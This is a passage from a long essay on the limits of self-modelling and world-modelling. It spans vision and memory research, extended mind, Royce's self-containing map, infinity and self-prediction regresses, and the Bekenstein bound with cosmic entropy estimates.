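Tom and Jerry, a pair of toy cars, needed even less. Each had four sensors that detected only whether something was near. The sensors supplied four bits at a time, as many as the memory in the 12-cell row can hold. The whole control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates, and it let the cars avoid obstacles, wander and follow moving objects.

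### How much people remember of what they see

O'Regan and Noë allow that the brain stores some knowledge. On their account, a person who sees a bottle has practical knowledge of how their sensations would change if their eyes moved up to its neck or down to its label. People feel that they see a whole scene at once because they can look at any part of it almost immediately. O'Regan and Noë compare this to a refrigerator light, which seems to be always on because it is on whenever someone opens the door to check.

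They also point out that people usually notice sudden changes in a scene because these changes attract attention. Ordinary memory gives no such signal when someone forgets a Latin noun overnight.

In 1997 Ronald Rensink, O'Regan and James Clark found a way to stop a change in a picture from drawing attention. They alternated two versions of a photograph that differed in one respect, and showed a blank screen for 80 milliseconds between them. The blanks made the whole screen flicker, which masked the change. People took about 11 seconds on average to find a change to something of minor interest, and about 5 seconds if the change was to something central to the scene. Without the blanks, they took about a second. Psychologists call this failure to notice changes "change blindness".

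Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin showed in 1998 that people can fail to notice when the person they are talking to is replaced. An experimenter asked pedestrians on a university campus for directions. While they talked, two people carried a door between them, and a different experimenter took the first one's place. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians reported noticing the change.

Some philosophers and scientists concluded that the rich detail people seem to see is a "grand illusion". *Beyond the Grand Illusion* (2012) rejects this, because seeing is an activity that takes time, and people see the detail by exploring it. Change blindness is also weak evidence about how much people store. To notice a change, a person has to remember the first version and compare it with the second. The pedestrians may have remembered the first experimenter without comparing him with his replacement.

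Another experiment gives better evidence that people choose to look again instead of remembering. *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition* (Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues, 1997) describes a task in which people used a mouse to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. Someone who memorised two blocks at a time could copy eight blocks with four looks at the pattern, but people sometimes looked as many as 18 times.

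In *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, Pelz (1995) repeated the experiment with real blocks and recorded people's eye, head and hand movements. Participants used one hand to copy a pattern of eight blocks in four colours as quickly as they could without making errors. They looked at the pattern an average of 1.51 times per block. Most often, they looked at the pattern, picked up a block, looked at the pattern again and put the block down. Pelz thinks they looked once for the colour and once for the position. Specifying one of four colours takes 2 bits and one of eight positions takes 3, while specifying the colours of all eight blocks takes 16.

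People in an earlier version of the task could copy up to four blocks from memory with few errors, so limited memory capacity doesn't explain the repeated looks. Pelz's explanation is that remembering takes more effort than moving the eyes. Luo and Franchak (2022) list other things that affect how much people rely on memory rather than looking, including time pressure, how serious mistakes are and how predictable the information is. People also learned something about the pattern as they worked. On average, they looked at it 2.0 times for the first block and 1.2 times for the last.

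*Deictic codes, embodiment of cognition, and the real world* (1997) objects that such experiments neglect meaning, purpose and learning. This is reasonable, since people have little reason to remember a random pattern of blocks, unlike the location of the knives in a kitchen where they cook every day.

Other studies have found that people store quite a lot of what they see. Hayhoe, Karn and colleagues (2001) found that people copying blocks use precise memories of where things are to aim their eyes. In a reply to O'Regan and Noë, Ryan and Cohen (2001) cite memory research showing that the brain stores information about objects and their arrangement, and that this information guides where people look and helps them detect changes. In 2008 Timothy Brady, Talia Konkle and colleagues showed people 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each, then asked them to pick out the pictures they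 had seen from pairs. People were right 92 per cent of the time when the other picture showed a completely different object, and 87 per cent of the time when it showed the same object in a different state, such as a cupboard with its door open instead of closed.

These results count against the claim that people have only a sparse record of what they see. But the people copying blocks chose to look again when they could have remembered, which supports the weaker claim that looking can replace some storage.

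### The cost of knowing where to look

Suppose the reasoner in the 12-cell row has a sensor that can read any one of cells 1 to 8. To look up a digit, the reasoner needs 3 bits to hold the cell's number and 1 to hold the digit. These fit in its four memory cells, while storing all eight digits would take 8 bits. In general, specifying one of N places takes log₂ N bits. With a million outer cells, the reasoner would need 20 bits for the address and 1 for the digit, while storing every digit would take a million.

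By Sagan's estimate, a brain cannot store even one bit about each of the 10¹⁶ atoms in a grain of salt. It could still store the address of any one atom, which takes 54 bits. This does not contradict the counting proof, which applies only to a reasoner with a fixed decoder.

Ballard and colleagues describe a computer program that looked things up in this way. It learned to pick up a green block that had another block on top of it. At first the program had information only about the block it was looking at. If that block was blue, the program could not determine whether to pick it up, because the blue block might be on top of the green one or already on the table. The researchers solved this by adding a second pointer to track another place in the scene. With both pointers, the program's description of its situation took 20 bits. Ballard and colleagues say that copying a tower of blocks takes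 three pointers, however tall the tower is, because the original tower and the unfinished copy hold the rest of the information.

Answering some questions takes more memory than storing either the address or the answer. The number of 1s in cells 1 to 8 fits in the row's four memory cells. But a reasoner that counts them by reading the cells in order also has to remember how many cells it has read. The two numbers have 45 possible combinations, so this method takes 6 bits.

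Looking also takes time. Ballard and colleagues estimate that people make on the order of 100,000 rapid eye movements a day, or about 3 billion in 80 years. If an instrument showed one atom at each look, a person would still need more than 3 million lifetimes to look at every atom in the grain of salt. A reasoner who consults the world can therefore get any one fact, but not all of them together.

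### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers imagine a man named Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook. A woman named Inga goes to the same museum after recalling the address from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she thought about it. The notebook guides Otto's actions as memory guides Inga's, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason why a belief must be inside the head.

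Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person could look up as part of the mind. They count Otto's notebook because he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, can get at the information easily, and automatically accepts what he reads. He also wrote the entries because he believed them at the time, although Clark and Chalmers are less sure this is necessary. They think the Internet would usually fail several of these tests.

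If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, his memory is larger and the rest of the world is smaller. A notebook with 200 pages, 2,000 characters per page and 8 bits per character would add 3.2 million bits to his memory. The counting proof applies to any division of the world into memory and everything else, so it still applies to Otto. If memory included the whole world, nothing would be left outside it to describe, and the world would be its own memory only in the trivial sense that everything is in the state it is in.

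Although a notebook is outside the head, it is still a stored description. It can therefore be wrong, unlike the world that Brooks's robots sensed. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake and walks to the wrong street.

Storing the location of a short fact can take more memory than storing the fact. Picking out one of about 220 numbered streets takes 8 bits, while picking out one of 6,000 lines in a notebook takes 13. Otto can save memory by remembering only that such facts are in the notebook, but then he has to search for the right page, which takes longer.

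### What a reasoner cannot look at

In 1991 the cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks, whom he took to claim that 97 per cent of behaviour needs no representation. Kirsh accepted that sensing is enough when the situation determines what to do. But he thought that many everyday activities require more than sensing, such as predicting what others will do, taking precautions against dangers one can't yet see, following new recipes and working out how much paper is needed to wrap a package.

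In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry" and described two kinds. Some involve things that are absent, don't exist or would happen only if something else did. Others involve things that share no simple physical feature. For example, a gold ring and a rare stamp are both valuable but look nothing alike, so no simple sensor could detect value.

Brooks had already answered the complaint that his robots could not do some particular task. He wrote that nobody complains that a medical program can't climb mountains, and that researchers who build robots should also be allowed to solve problems one at a time. That request is fair, but it doesn't explain how a robot could deal with something it cannot sense.

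Toto, a robot from Brooks's group, used a map to deal with places it could not sense. As it moved around, it recognised landmarks such as walls and corridors, gave each new one its own small program, and linked the programs for neighbouring landmarks. When somebody pressed a button to send Toto to a place, a signal spread through the links from the goal and guided the robot there. Brooks emphasised that Toto had no central map, because each program held only a part of it. But the links still recorded which places were next to each other while Toto was somewhere else. They took up capacity like any other record, and they could be out of date if somebody blocked a corridor.

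Iris van Rooij, Raoul Bongers and Pim Haselager offered a different answer in 2002. They handed people rods that got longer or shorter from one trial to the next and asked whether they could reach a distant object with each rod. The answers depended partly on the earlier trials. The researchers explained this with a model in which a judgement settles on "yes" or "no" without any internal picture of the reach. This may show that imagining an action takes less representation than Clark and Toribio supposed. But people were holding the rod and had to imagine only the action, and the earlier trials must have left some trace in memory.

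People can sometimes find out what would happen by trying it. In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Clark and Chalmers describe a study by Kirsh and Paul Maglio, which found that turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often turn the shape on the screen to see whether it will fit. This works because they can turn the shape back if it doesn't fit.

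A reasoner can also answer some questions about the future by looking at the present. Under the original law of the 12-cell row, the digit that will be in cell 3 after five ticks is now in cell 6, so a reasoner that knows the law can look there. But in the Game of Life, a cell's state a hundred steps ahead can depend on tens of thousands of cells, which may change while the reasoner is reading them. The reasoner could wait a hundred steps and look at the cell, but that would be too late if it needed the answer in order to act.

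A reasoner can consult the past only through the traces it left. A geologist can learn about an ancient flood from rocks, but nobody can read a letter that was burned before anyone copied it. Distant things are also hard to consult, because a telescope shows a star only as it was when the light left it. Even when something is within reach, observing it may disturb it, especially in quantum physics.

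Trying out an irreversible action cannot help a reasoner decide whether to take it. A town considering demolishing its only bridge can inspect the bridge, count the traffic and study other towns that have lost theirs. But it cannot observe its own future without the bridge until the bridge is gone, so it has to predict the consequences from a model.

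## Whether a complete model must contain itself without end

If a library's complete account of the universe has to describe itself, it also has to describe that description, and so on. Ismael observes in *The Open Universe* that physicists seldom face this problem because they usually model something other than themselves.

The counting proof showed that a memory needs no extra storage to describe itself. A separate objection, the regress, is that a complete self-description can never be finished, however much storage there is.

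### Royce's map of England

The American philosopher Josiah Royce gave the best-known example in his 1899 essay *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*. He imagined people levelling a piece of ground in England and drawing a perfectly exact map of the country on it. Every detail of the country's surface, natural or artificial, must have its own matching detail on the map. The map is one of the artificial details, so it must contain a smaller map of itself. That map must contain a still smaller one, and the series can never end, because a last map with no map inside it would be missing a detail.

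An ordinary map of England can lie on English ground without any such difficulty, because nobody expects it to show everything.

Royce admitted that nobody could make the exact map, but he wanted to know what the plan implies. People who draw the maps one after another will never finish. But suppose a revelation assured us that a perfect map of England already exists somewhere in England, however it got there. Then infinitely many maps would exist there at once, one inside another, and nobody would have to finish drawing them. Royce therefore thought of the endless series as a definite structure that follows from one simple plan, not as a failure to complete a task.

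### Dedekind's definition of infinity

Royce took this idea from the mathematician Richard Dedekind. Dedekind called a collection infinite if its members can be matched one to one with those of a proper part, meaning a part that leaves something out. This defines an infinite collection by a property it has, whereas people usually define it by something it lacks, such as a last member.

The whole numbers have this property, because doubling pairs each of them with its own even number.

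In *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell calls the even numbers a "map" of all the whole numbers. The multiples of 4 are then a map of that map, the multiples of 8 are a map of the multiples of 4, and so on. Doubling produces every one of these maps. It pairs 3 with 6 and, because 6 is also a whole number, pairs 6 with 12. Royce made the same point about a map of England drawn inside England, where the rule for how the first map represents the country also determines every map within it.

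A finite collection cannot match a proper part of itself. If someone pairs ten coins with nine of them, two of the ten must share a partner. Royce noted that a finite thing can still match the whole of itself exactly, as a crystal does when it looks the same after a quarter turn. But this doesn't help a reasoner, whose model must fit into one part of the world.

Dedekind also tried to prove that infinite collections exist, using his own thoughts. For anything he could think about, there was the further thought that he could think about it. Different things give different thoughts of this kind, and some things he could think about, such as himself, are not such thoughts. The collection of everything he could think about therefore matches a proper part of itself. Royce gave the example of someone who thinks "Today is Tuesday", then "That was one of my thoughts", then "So was that", and so on.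 He took the complete series to be the form of a perfectly self-aware mind, though he accepted that no human mind is like this from moment to moment.

Dedekind's proof that infinite collections exist is less convincing than his definition of them. A person has only finitely many thoughts in a lifetime, so the proof has to include thoughts that someone could have but never does. A critic can ask why these possible thoughts should count as a collection that exists.

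### Bradley's objection

Royce was answering the British philosopher F. H. Bradley, who regarded endless structures as a sign of contradiction. According to Royce, this was why Bradley dismissed space and time as appearance, and Bradley would have rejected the perfect map as contradictory too. Royce replied that even someone who rejects the map must accept that the plan to make it implies an endless series. That is true, but it doesn't show that the plan makes sense, because contradictory plans have implications too.

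Dedekind's definition allows a better reply. Leibniz had argued that infinite numbers are impossible because the numbers can be paired with the even numbers, and a part cannot equal the whole. Russell (1901), in *Mathematics and the Metaphysicians*, credits the mathematician Georg Cantor with discovering that every supposed proof against infinity relies on the same maxim, that a part has fewer members than the whole. The maxim holds for finite collections, but Russell thought that keeping it for infinite ones leads to contradictions, while giving it up leads only to "oddities".

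Russell's *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903) also distinguishes an "objectionable" endless regress from an "innocent" one. A regress is objectionable if nobody can say what a statement means without first completing the series, whereas an innocent regress starts from a statement that already has a clear meaning and implies endless further statements. The regress of maps seems innocent, because people can understand the sentence "England contains a perfect map of itself" before thinking about the smaller maps.

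These replies answer the charge of contradiction, but they don't show that England has room for infinitely many maps, which depends on what England is made of.

### A map made of atoms

Suppose a country 600 kilometres long contains a map of itself at a scale of 1 to 1,000. The map is 600 metres long. The map inside it is 0.6 metres long, and the next three are 0.6 millimetres, 0.6 micrometres and 0.6 nanometres long. Neighbouring atoms in a solid are typically 0.2 to 0.3 nanometres apart, so the fifth map is only two or three atoms long. That is too small to show the country, so the series stops there.

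However, exactness is lost much earlier, at the largest map. This 600-metre map is a thousandth as long and a thousandth as wide as the country, so its surface has about a millionth as many atoms, and each has to stand for roughly a million atoms on the ground. A finite collection of atoms cannot be matched one-to-one with a proper part of itself, so even this map is only a summary. An exact map is impossible in a world of atoms because the map has too few parts, not because of the regress, and this would be true even if the map did not have to show itself.

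The series can end early if a summary is enough. Suppose the surveyors promise to show everything in the country that is at least a metre long. The 600-metre map is long enough to count, so they draw it on itself as a rectangle 0.6 metres long and fill in its larger features. The rectangle is less than a metre long, so they don't have to draw it again, and the series ends with one map and one picture of it.

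### A map in continuous space

If matter and space were infinitely divisible, the series of maps within maps could continue forever. A short line has as many points as a long one, so a small map could have a separate point for every point of the country. The smaller maps would take up no extra ground, because each lies inside the one before.

The maps would close in on a single spot. Royce called it a "limiting point" and said that its position could be determined exactly. Suppose a straight road crosses the country from one end to the other, and the map shows the road as a line lying along the road itself. The line starts at the 200-kilometre mark and runs in the same direction as the road. A place x kilometres along the road then appears on the map at

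200 + x/1,000 kilometres.

A place lies exactly under its own picture if x = 200 + x/1,000. The only solution is x = 200/0.999, or about 200.2002 kilometres. Every smaller map also contains this point and shows it in the same position.

Such a point exists however the mapmakers turn the map, as long as the whole map lies inside the country. This follows from the contraction-mapping theorem, which covers any rule that sends every point of a region, including its edges, to a point in the same region and always brings two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Such a rule leaves exactly one point where it is. There cannot be two, because the map would have to show them a thousand times closer together than they are, yet points left in place stay the same distance apart. There must be one, because the nested maps shrink towards zero size and a single point lies inside them all.

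In this sense, an endless regress can fit into a finite space and leave nothing out. The place at 200.2002 kilometres, its picture and the picture of its picture are all in the same spot.

### Tristram Shandy's autobiography

A regress can also take place over time. Tristram Shandy, the narrator of a novel by Laurence Sterne, takes two years to write about the first two days of his life. Russell asked what would happen if Shandy carried on at this rate for ever.

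Shandy describes one day of his life each year, so he falls about 364 days further behind every year. After 50 years, he is about 18,200 days behind. But he describes the hundredth day in the hundredth year, the thousandth day in the thousandth year, and so on. If he lives for ever and never tires of the work, he will describe each day in some year. The days match the years one to one, just as the whole numbers match the even numbers.

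This is compatible with his falling further and further behind. His thousandth day comes before his third birthday, and he finishes describing it about 997 years later. He eventually describes each day, but after the beginning there is no time when he has described every day so far.

A faster writer could almost catch up. Suppose a woman needs half a day to describe each day, and she starts with ten years of her life to write about. She describes those ten years in five years, the five years of writing in two and a half, that period in one and a quarter, and so on. These periods add up to ten years, so after ten years of writing she would catch up with the present. The arithmetic is the same as for the nested maps, except that each stage is half as long as the one before, instead of a thousandth. But like the maps, the stages would have to shrink without limit. Every real sentence takes some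 time to write, so she will always be about a sentence behind.

### Popper's predictor

The regress that Popper named after Tristram Shandy concerns machines that predict themselves. To calculate its own future, a machine needs a description of its present state. Recording that state in its memory changes the memory, so the record describes the machine as it was a moment earlier. The machine can record the change, but this changes the memory again, so it never has a record of its latest record.

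In Svozil's version of the regress, to predict myself completely I have to predict myself making the prediction, which means also predicting myself making that second prediction, and so on.

If every record needs another record to describe it, a faster machine will not escape this regress. But some records can describe themselves. The sentence "This sentence has five words" correctly gives its own length. The writer has to choose a number that will be correct once it is on the page. The election forecast of 60 per cent worked the same way, because it allowed for the effect of its own announcement.

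A memory can even stay up to date without recording anything. The memory in the regular 12-cell row did so because it and the world changed together.

Popper's regress therefore applies to a machine that finds out its state by recording it and then has to record how the recording changed that state. It doesn't show that a correct and current self-description is impossible. But few real machines are likely to have memories that change in step with everything they describe.

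### Pictures and codes

Royce's argument depends on treating the map as a picture. An exact picture must have a separate part for every part of the thing, so a picture inside the thing must also have parts for its own parts. A code doesn't need a separate part for every part of the thing it represents. The word "England", for example, stands for the whole country with only seven letters.

The mapmakers could replace the smaller maps with a note: "In this rectangle, draw the whole country again at a thousandth of the size." The note is finite, and it specifies every map in the series. Royce's description of his plan is a similar note, a single sentence that implies infinitely many maps. The reader still needs to know English and how to draw, so part of the content is in the decoder, as it was with Weaver's relay.

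Svozil gives a book on electromagnetism as an everyday example of a description smaller than its subject. The laws in the book also cover the light that reflects from its pages, though the book needs no separate chapter on it.

A general statement can deal with a series of facts in the same way. Royce extended his argument from England to the whole universe. Anyone who supposes that some fact exists creates a second fact, the supposition, and a complete account has to include both. A thought about the supposition adds a third. An account that lists such facts one by one might never end, but the first thought and the statement "Every thought in this series except the first is about the one before" together describe the whole series. This assumes that the thoughts follow a rule. If they don't, the account needs more information because the thoughts vary, not because of self-reference.

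Von Neumann's self-copying machine avoids an endless regress of blueprints by using one coded blueprint in two ways. The copy needs a blueprint too, so the blueprint would seem to need a picture of itself, which would need its own picture, and so on. But the blueprint describes only a constructor, which builds whatever a blueprint specifies, a copier, which duplicates blueprints, and a controller, which runs them both. It does not describe itself. The machine first follows the blueprint to build a new constructor, copier and controller. It then copies the blueprint mark by mark, without following the instructions, and attaches the copy to the new machine, which now has everything the old one had. Living cells also use DNA in two ways, reading its genes to make proteins and copying it before they divide.

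An English instruction can use its own words twice in this way:

Write this down twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this down twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction will write out all of it, including the part in quotation marks. The quoted words only have to appear twice, once as an instruction and once as text to copy, so they don't contain a smaller quotation of themselves.

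Calude and colleagues describe self-reproduction as one application of a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. The theorem guarantees that for any computable task that uses a program's text, there is a program that carries out the task on its own text. For example, a program can count its own letters, or work out step by step what it would do with a given input. To do this, the program doesn't need to store one complete copy of itself inside another.

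### Which self-models the regress rules out

A reasoner made of finitely many parts cannot hold an exact picture of the whole world. The picture would have fewer parts than the world, and nesting more pictures inside it would not help. In a continuous world, an exact picture is logically possible but needs infinitely fine detail. In either kind of world, a reasoner that uses a code can describe itself completely if it has a short enough description. The regress of models within models therefore doesn't by itself rule out a complete self-model.

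Such a self-model may still omit the current state of what it describes. The blueprint in von Neumann's machine specifies the machine at the start, but not its progress. Halfway through the work, the machine may have built a new constructor but not yet a copier, and the blueprint would not show this. If the machine kept a running record of its progress, each entry would change its memory, and Popper's regress would begin.

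The machine could instead add a clock that counts its steps. If the machine is deterministic and nothing outside disturbs it, its blueprint, starting position and clock time are enough to describe its complete state, including the clock and the blueprint. This description stays true without a new entry for every change. But the machine needs time to compute its current state from the description, and it keeps changing as it does so, so the answer may be out of date by the time it is ready.

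## How much matter can store and how much the universe holds

The counting proof might not apply to a memory with infinitely many distinguishable states. Physicists have good reasons, mostly from the study of black holes, to think that no memory of limited size and energy can have infinitely many.

### Lowering a box into a black hole

Nothing that falls into a black hole can get out, not even light. In the early 1970s the physicist Jacob Bekenstein saw that this threatened the second law of thermodynamics. If someone threw in a box of hot gas, the gas's entropy would vanish from the outside world. Bekenstein proposed that the hole has an entropy of its own, proportional to the area of its horizon, or boundary, and that the sum of the hole's entropy and the entropy outside never falls. Stephen Hawking's discovery that black holes radiate then showed that the hole's entropy, in units of k,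 is a quarter of the horizon's area in Planck units. One Planck unit of area is the area of a square with sides of 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres.

For the total entropy never to fall, there must be a limit to how much entropy a box of a given size and energy can hold. Raphael Bousso's review *The holographic principle* derives this limit from a trick suggested by Robert Geroch. An engineer slowly lowers the box toward a black hole on a rope and lets its weight drive a generator. The closer the box gets to the horizon, the more of its energy the engineer recovers, and the less remains to enlarge the hole. A box of no size could go all the way down and add no energy to the hole, so its entropy would disappear without any increase in the hole's entropy to make up for it.

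A real box of radius R has to stop while its centre is still a distance R from the horizon. If the hole's radius b is much larger than R, the box still has a fraction R/2b of its original energy E. For a box 10 centimetres in radius and a hole 1 kilometre in radius, this fraction is 1 in 20,000. When the box drops in, each unit of energy raises the hole's entropy by 4πkb/ħc, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Multiplying this by the energy ER/2b cancels b, so the hole gains 2πkRE/ħc. The box cannot have held more entropy than the hole gains, so

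S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc.

This is the Bekenstein bound. An object with a mass of 1 kilogram and a radius of 10 centimetres has an energy of about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so its bound is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

The derivation is weak for very flat boxes. Such a box can get much closer to the horizon, so the same reasoning gives a limit that shrinks to zero with the box's height, although the box can still hold plenty of entropy. William Unruh and Robert Wald replied that radiation near the horizon would push the box upwards, and concluded that the second law doesn't need the Bekenstein bound. Bekenstein thought the push mattered only for very flat boxes. According to *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (Hayden and Wang, 2023), physicists now widely accept a more precise version of the bound that Horacio Casini proved. This version measures how well anyone can distinguish the matter in a region from empty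 space.

If the bound holds, a memory of finite size and energy has finitely many distinguishable states. Even if space is continuous, such a memory could not use the infinite detail of space to hold Royce's exact map.

### Why the limit grows with area

A second limit on how much a region can store depends only on its size. Leonard Susskind recalls working it out in *Holographic Views of the World*. Suppose a region held more entropy than a black hole just large enough to fit inside it. Adding enough matter would collapse the region into that black hole and lower the total entropy, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. So the entropy inside a sphere can't exceed a quarter of the sphere's surface area in Planck units. For a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, that is about 1.7 × 10⁶⁸ bits. Only a black hole reaches this limit, and one of that size has the mass of about 11 Earths.

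Doubling the radius of a sphere gives it eight times the volume but only four times the maximum information it can hold. This is because storing information takes energy, and too much energy in one place forms a black hole. The most energy a sphere can contain without collapsing is proportional to its radius. The Bekenstein bound is proportional to energy times radius, so at this maximum energy it grows with the square of the radius, as area does.

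Bousso considers a sphere 1 centimetre in radius, which contains about 10⁹⁹ cubes one Planck length across. One bit per cube would seem to allow 10⁹⁹ bits. Each cube on its own can hold up to one Planck mass, about 2 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms, without collapsing. But the whole sphere collapses when it contains about 10³³ Planck masses, so nearly all the cubes have to stay almost empty.

### The densest memories so far

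A microSD card on sale in 2025 could hold 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and weighed about a quarter of a gram. A kilogram of these cards holds about 6 × 10¹⁶ bits. DNA can store much more per kilogram. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski stored files in it at 215 petabytes per gram, which is 1.7 × 10²¹ bits per kilogram. That is still about 10²¹ times less than the Bekenstein bound for a kilogram in the 10-centimetre sphere.

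The gap is so large because nearly all the energy of ordinary matter is in the mass of its atoms, where it stores very little information. Quantum computers can already store one bit in the spin of a single atomic nucleus, as Lloyd noted in *Computational capacity of the universe*. At one bit per atom, a kilogram of carbon would hold 5 × 10²⁵ bits. If an engineer could turn the whole kilogram into light and trap it in the sphere, the light would have a temperature of about 400 million kelvin and could hold about 3 × 10³¹ bits. The bound is still almost 10¹¹ times higher, far above what any practical memory could hold.

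### Which information the bound limits

The Bekenstein bound limits entropy, and people often assume that it also limits every kind of stored information. Hayden and Wang tested this by calculating how much information a sender, Alice, can get to a receiver, Bob. Alice is at rest and can use all of space. Bob accelerates steadily, so light from part of space can never catch up with him, and space that looks empty to Alice looks to him full of warm radiation. Alice creates one particle of any of d species, and Bob has to identify its species despite the radiation.

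The radiation keeps the amount of information Bob can reliably receive within the Bekenstein bound for the energy he measures. This holds for both bits and qubits, their quantum counterparts. Without the radiation, each particle would carry log₂ d bits, and with enough species Alice could send as much information as she liked using very little energy. If the radiation is extremely hot, Bob gets only about 0.61 bits per particle, however many species Alice has. The limit depends on Bob's situation, since Alice can act anywhere and use any amount of energy.

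Zero-bits, a weaker kind of quantum information, can exceed this limit. Bob can use them to test whether Alice sent any particular quantum state he chooses, but he can't read out an unknown message. He receives at least log₂ d zero-bits per particle, so the number grows without limit as Alice adds species. Hayden and Wang found that the bound still holds for zero-bits if Alice and Bob are both restricted in space and energy.

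A reasoner's memory usually resembles this restricted case, because the reasoner writes and reads it in the same small region with limited energy. The reasoner can also read a written description only if it consists of ordinary bits. Zero-bits are therefore unlikely to let a reasoner store a complete description of the world, although they do show that the bound does not cover every kind of information.

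### How much the universe holds

In 2001 Lloyd estimated how much all the matter in the observable universe could store if it were one computer. Matter has the most entropy when it has all turned into radiation, and it could then hold about 10⁹⁰ bits. Applying the area bound to the whole observable universe, which also counts anything gravity could store, gives about 10¹²⁰ bits. Lloyd warned that an accurate figure would need a full quantum theory of gravity, which nobody has. He put the memory of all the world's computers at the time at no more than 10²¹ bits. A kilogram of DNA could hold more than that at Erlich and Zielinski's density.

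Energy also limits how fast a computer can work. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, or about 5 × 10⁵⁰ for a kilogram of matter. Lloyd used this limit to calculate that the universe can have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ operations since the big bang. He also treated his figures as the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately.

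Lloyd's 10⁹⁰ bits is the most that matter could hold. A census of entropy instead estimates how much entropy things have in their present condition. Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, give these figures, where 1 k equals about 1.44 bits:

| Component | Entropy in k |
|---|---|
| Cosmic event horizon | 2.99 × 10¹²² |
| Supermassive black holes | 8.56 × 10¹⁰¹ in the main calculation, about 2 × 10¹⁰³ in the closing summary |
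| Black holes left by stars | 5.35 × 10⁹⁶ in the main calculation, about 3 × 10¹⁰¹ in the closing summary |
| Cosmic microwave background | 5.20 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Neutrinos from the early universe | about 5 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Stars | about 10⁸² |

The cosmic event horizon is a sphere around us with a radius of 16.7 billion light-years. Light that sets out towards us now from beyond it will never arrive, because the expansion of space is speeding up. Gary Gibbons and Hawking argued that this horizon, like a black hole's, has an entropy equal to a quarter of its area. *Gibbons-Hawking Entropy and BMN Strings* (2025) points out that if all the matter inside the horizon formed one black hole, the hole's entropy would be comparable to the horizon's. But observers in different places have different horizons, so *How greedy is the Universe?* (Izaurieta, Quinzacara and Valdivia, 2026) counts the horizon's entropy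 separately.

The two totals for supermassive black holes differ by a factor of about 20, and the lower one is hard to believe. Izaurieta and colleagues use an estimate of these holes' combined mass that comes to about 5 × 10¹⁸ suns for the observable universe. If every hole had a mass of 10 million suns, the minimum that Profumo and colleagues counted, there would be 5 × 10¹¹ holes with about 10⁹¹ k each, for a total of 5 × 10¹⁰² k. The same combined mass in larger holes would have even more entropy, because a hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. Egan and Lineweaver (2010), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, got 3.1 × 10¹⁰⁴ k by including much larger holes than earlier researchers had.

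### A black hole with more entropy than the microwave background

A black hole's entropy is about 1.05 × 10⁷⁷ k times the square of its mass in suns. The one at the centre of the Milky Way has a mass of about 4.3 million suns, so its entropy is about 1.9 × 10⁹⁰ k. That is nearly four times the entropy of the microwave background in the observable universe, yet the black hole would easily fit inside Mercury's orbit. Frampton, Hsu and colleagues make the same comparison for a black hole of 10 million suns in *What is the entropy of the universe?* (2008).

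A tiny part of the world apparently has enough states to record the exact condition of radiation that fills the observable universe, which seems to undermine the storage argument.

But a reasoner could not read a record stored in a black hole. Once the black hole has settled down, anyone outside can observe only its mass, electric charge and rotation, so its vast number of internal states look identical.

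The hole's radiation might eventually carry the information out. According to *The holographic principle*, an outside observer would have to wait a time comparable to the hole's whole lifetime to extract a single bit. For the hole at the centre of the Milky Way, that lifetime is about 10⁸⁷ years. *Better Late than Never* (2009) finds that the wait is even longer, because the radiation is unrelated to what fell in until the very last fraction of the hole's life. The Milky Way's hole can't start shrinking yet. At about 10⁻¹⁴ kelvin, it is colder than the 2.7-kelvin microwave background, so it absorbs more radiation than it gives off.

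Writing information to the hole is also difficult. Frampton and colleagues point out that its entropy counts every way a black hole of that mass could have formed. Real black holes form from stars and gas, which have far less entropy. If black holes preserve information, the collapse cannot increase the number of possible states, so a real hole must be in one of a much smaller set of states. For a hole with the mass of 4.3 million suns that formed in a single collapse, their formula gives an entropy of at most about 10⁶⁷ k. To reach the other states, someone would have to start with a small hole and add faint radiation for far longer than the age of the universe.

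The comparison is also uneven, because the black hole's 1.9 × 10⁹⁰ k is the most entropy anything of its size can have, while the microwave background's 5.2 × 10⁸⁹ k is far below what the region it fills could hold. Frampton and colleagues put the area bound for the observable universe at about 10¹²³ k, roughly 10³³ times the hole's capacity. A complete record of the world would also have to cover the other black holes, whose combined entropy is far greater than this one's.

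### What an entropy figure can prove

The entropy assigned to a system depends on what someone knows about it. Frampton and colleagues start from the time when the microwave background began to travel freely, long before the first black holes formed. If the laws of physics never merge two states into one, the number of states compatible with what was true then has not changed since. For someone who could keep track of those states, most of the uncertainty about the universe's exact state is still in the radiation. Someone who knows only the present masses of the black holes is far more uncertain about the holes.

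The entropy of the microwave background is equivalent to about 7.5 × 10⁸⁹ bits, the information needed to pick out one state from all those with the same temperature and volume if all are equally likely. Whatever the entropy, the actual state might have a much shorter description, such as one based on a simple beginning and simple deterministic laws.

Entropy sets a minimum size for a memory that must be able to record any state compatible with what is already known. If a reasoner knows only the temperature and volume of the microwave background, then by the counting argument it needs a memory of at least 7.5 × 10⁸⁹ bits to be sure of being able to record the exact state. Under the Bekenstein bound, a memory with the size and mass of the Earth could hold at most about 10⁷⁵ bits, and one with the size and mass of the Sun about 4 × 10⁸².

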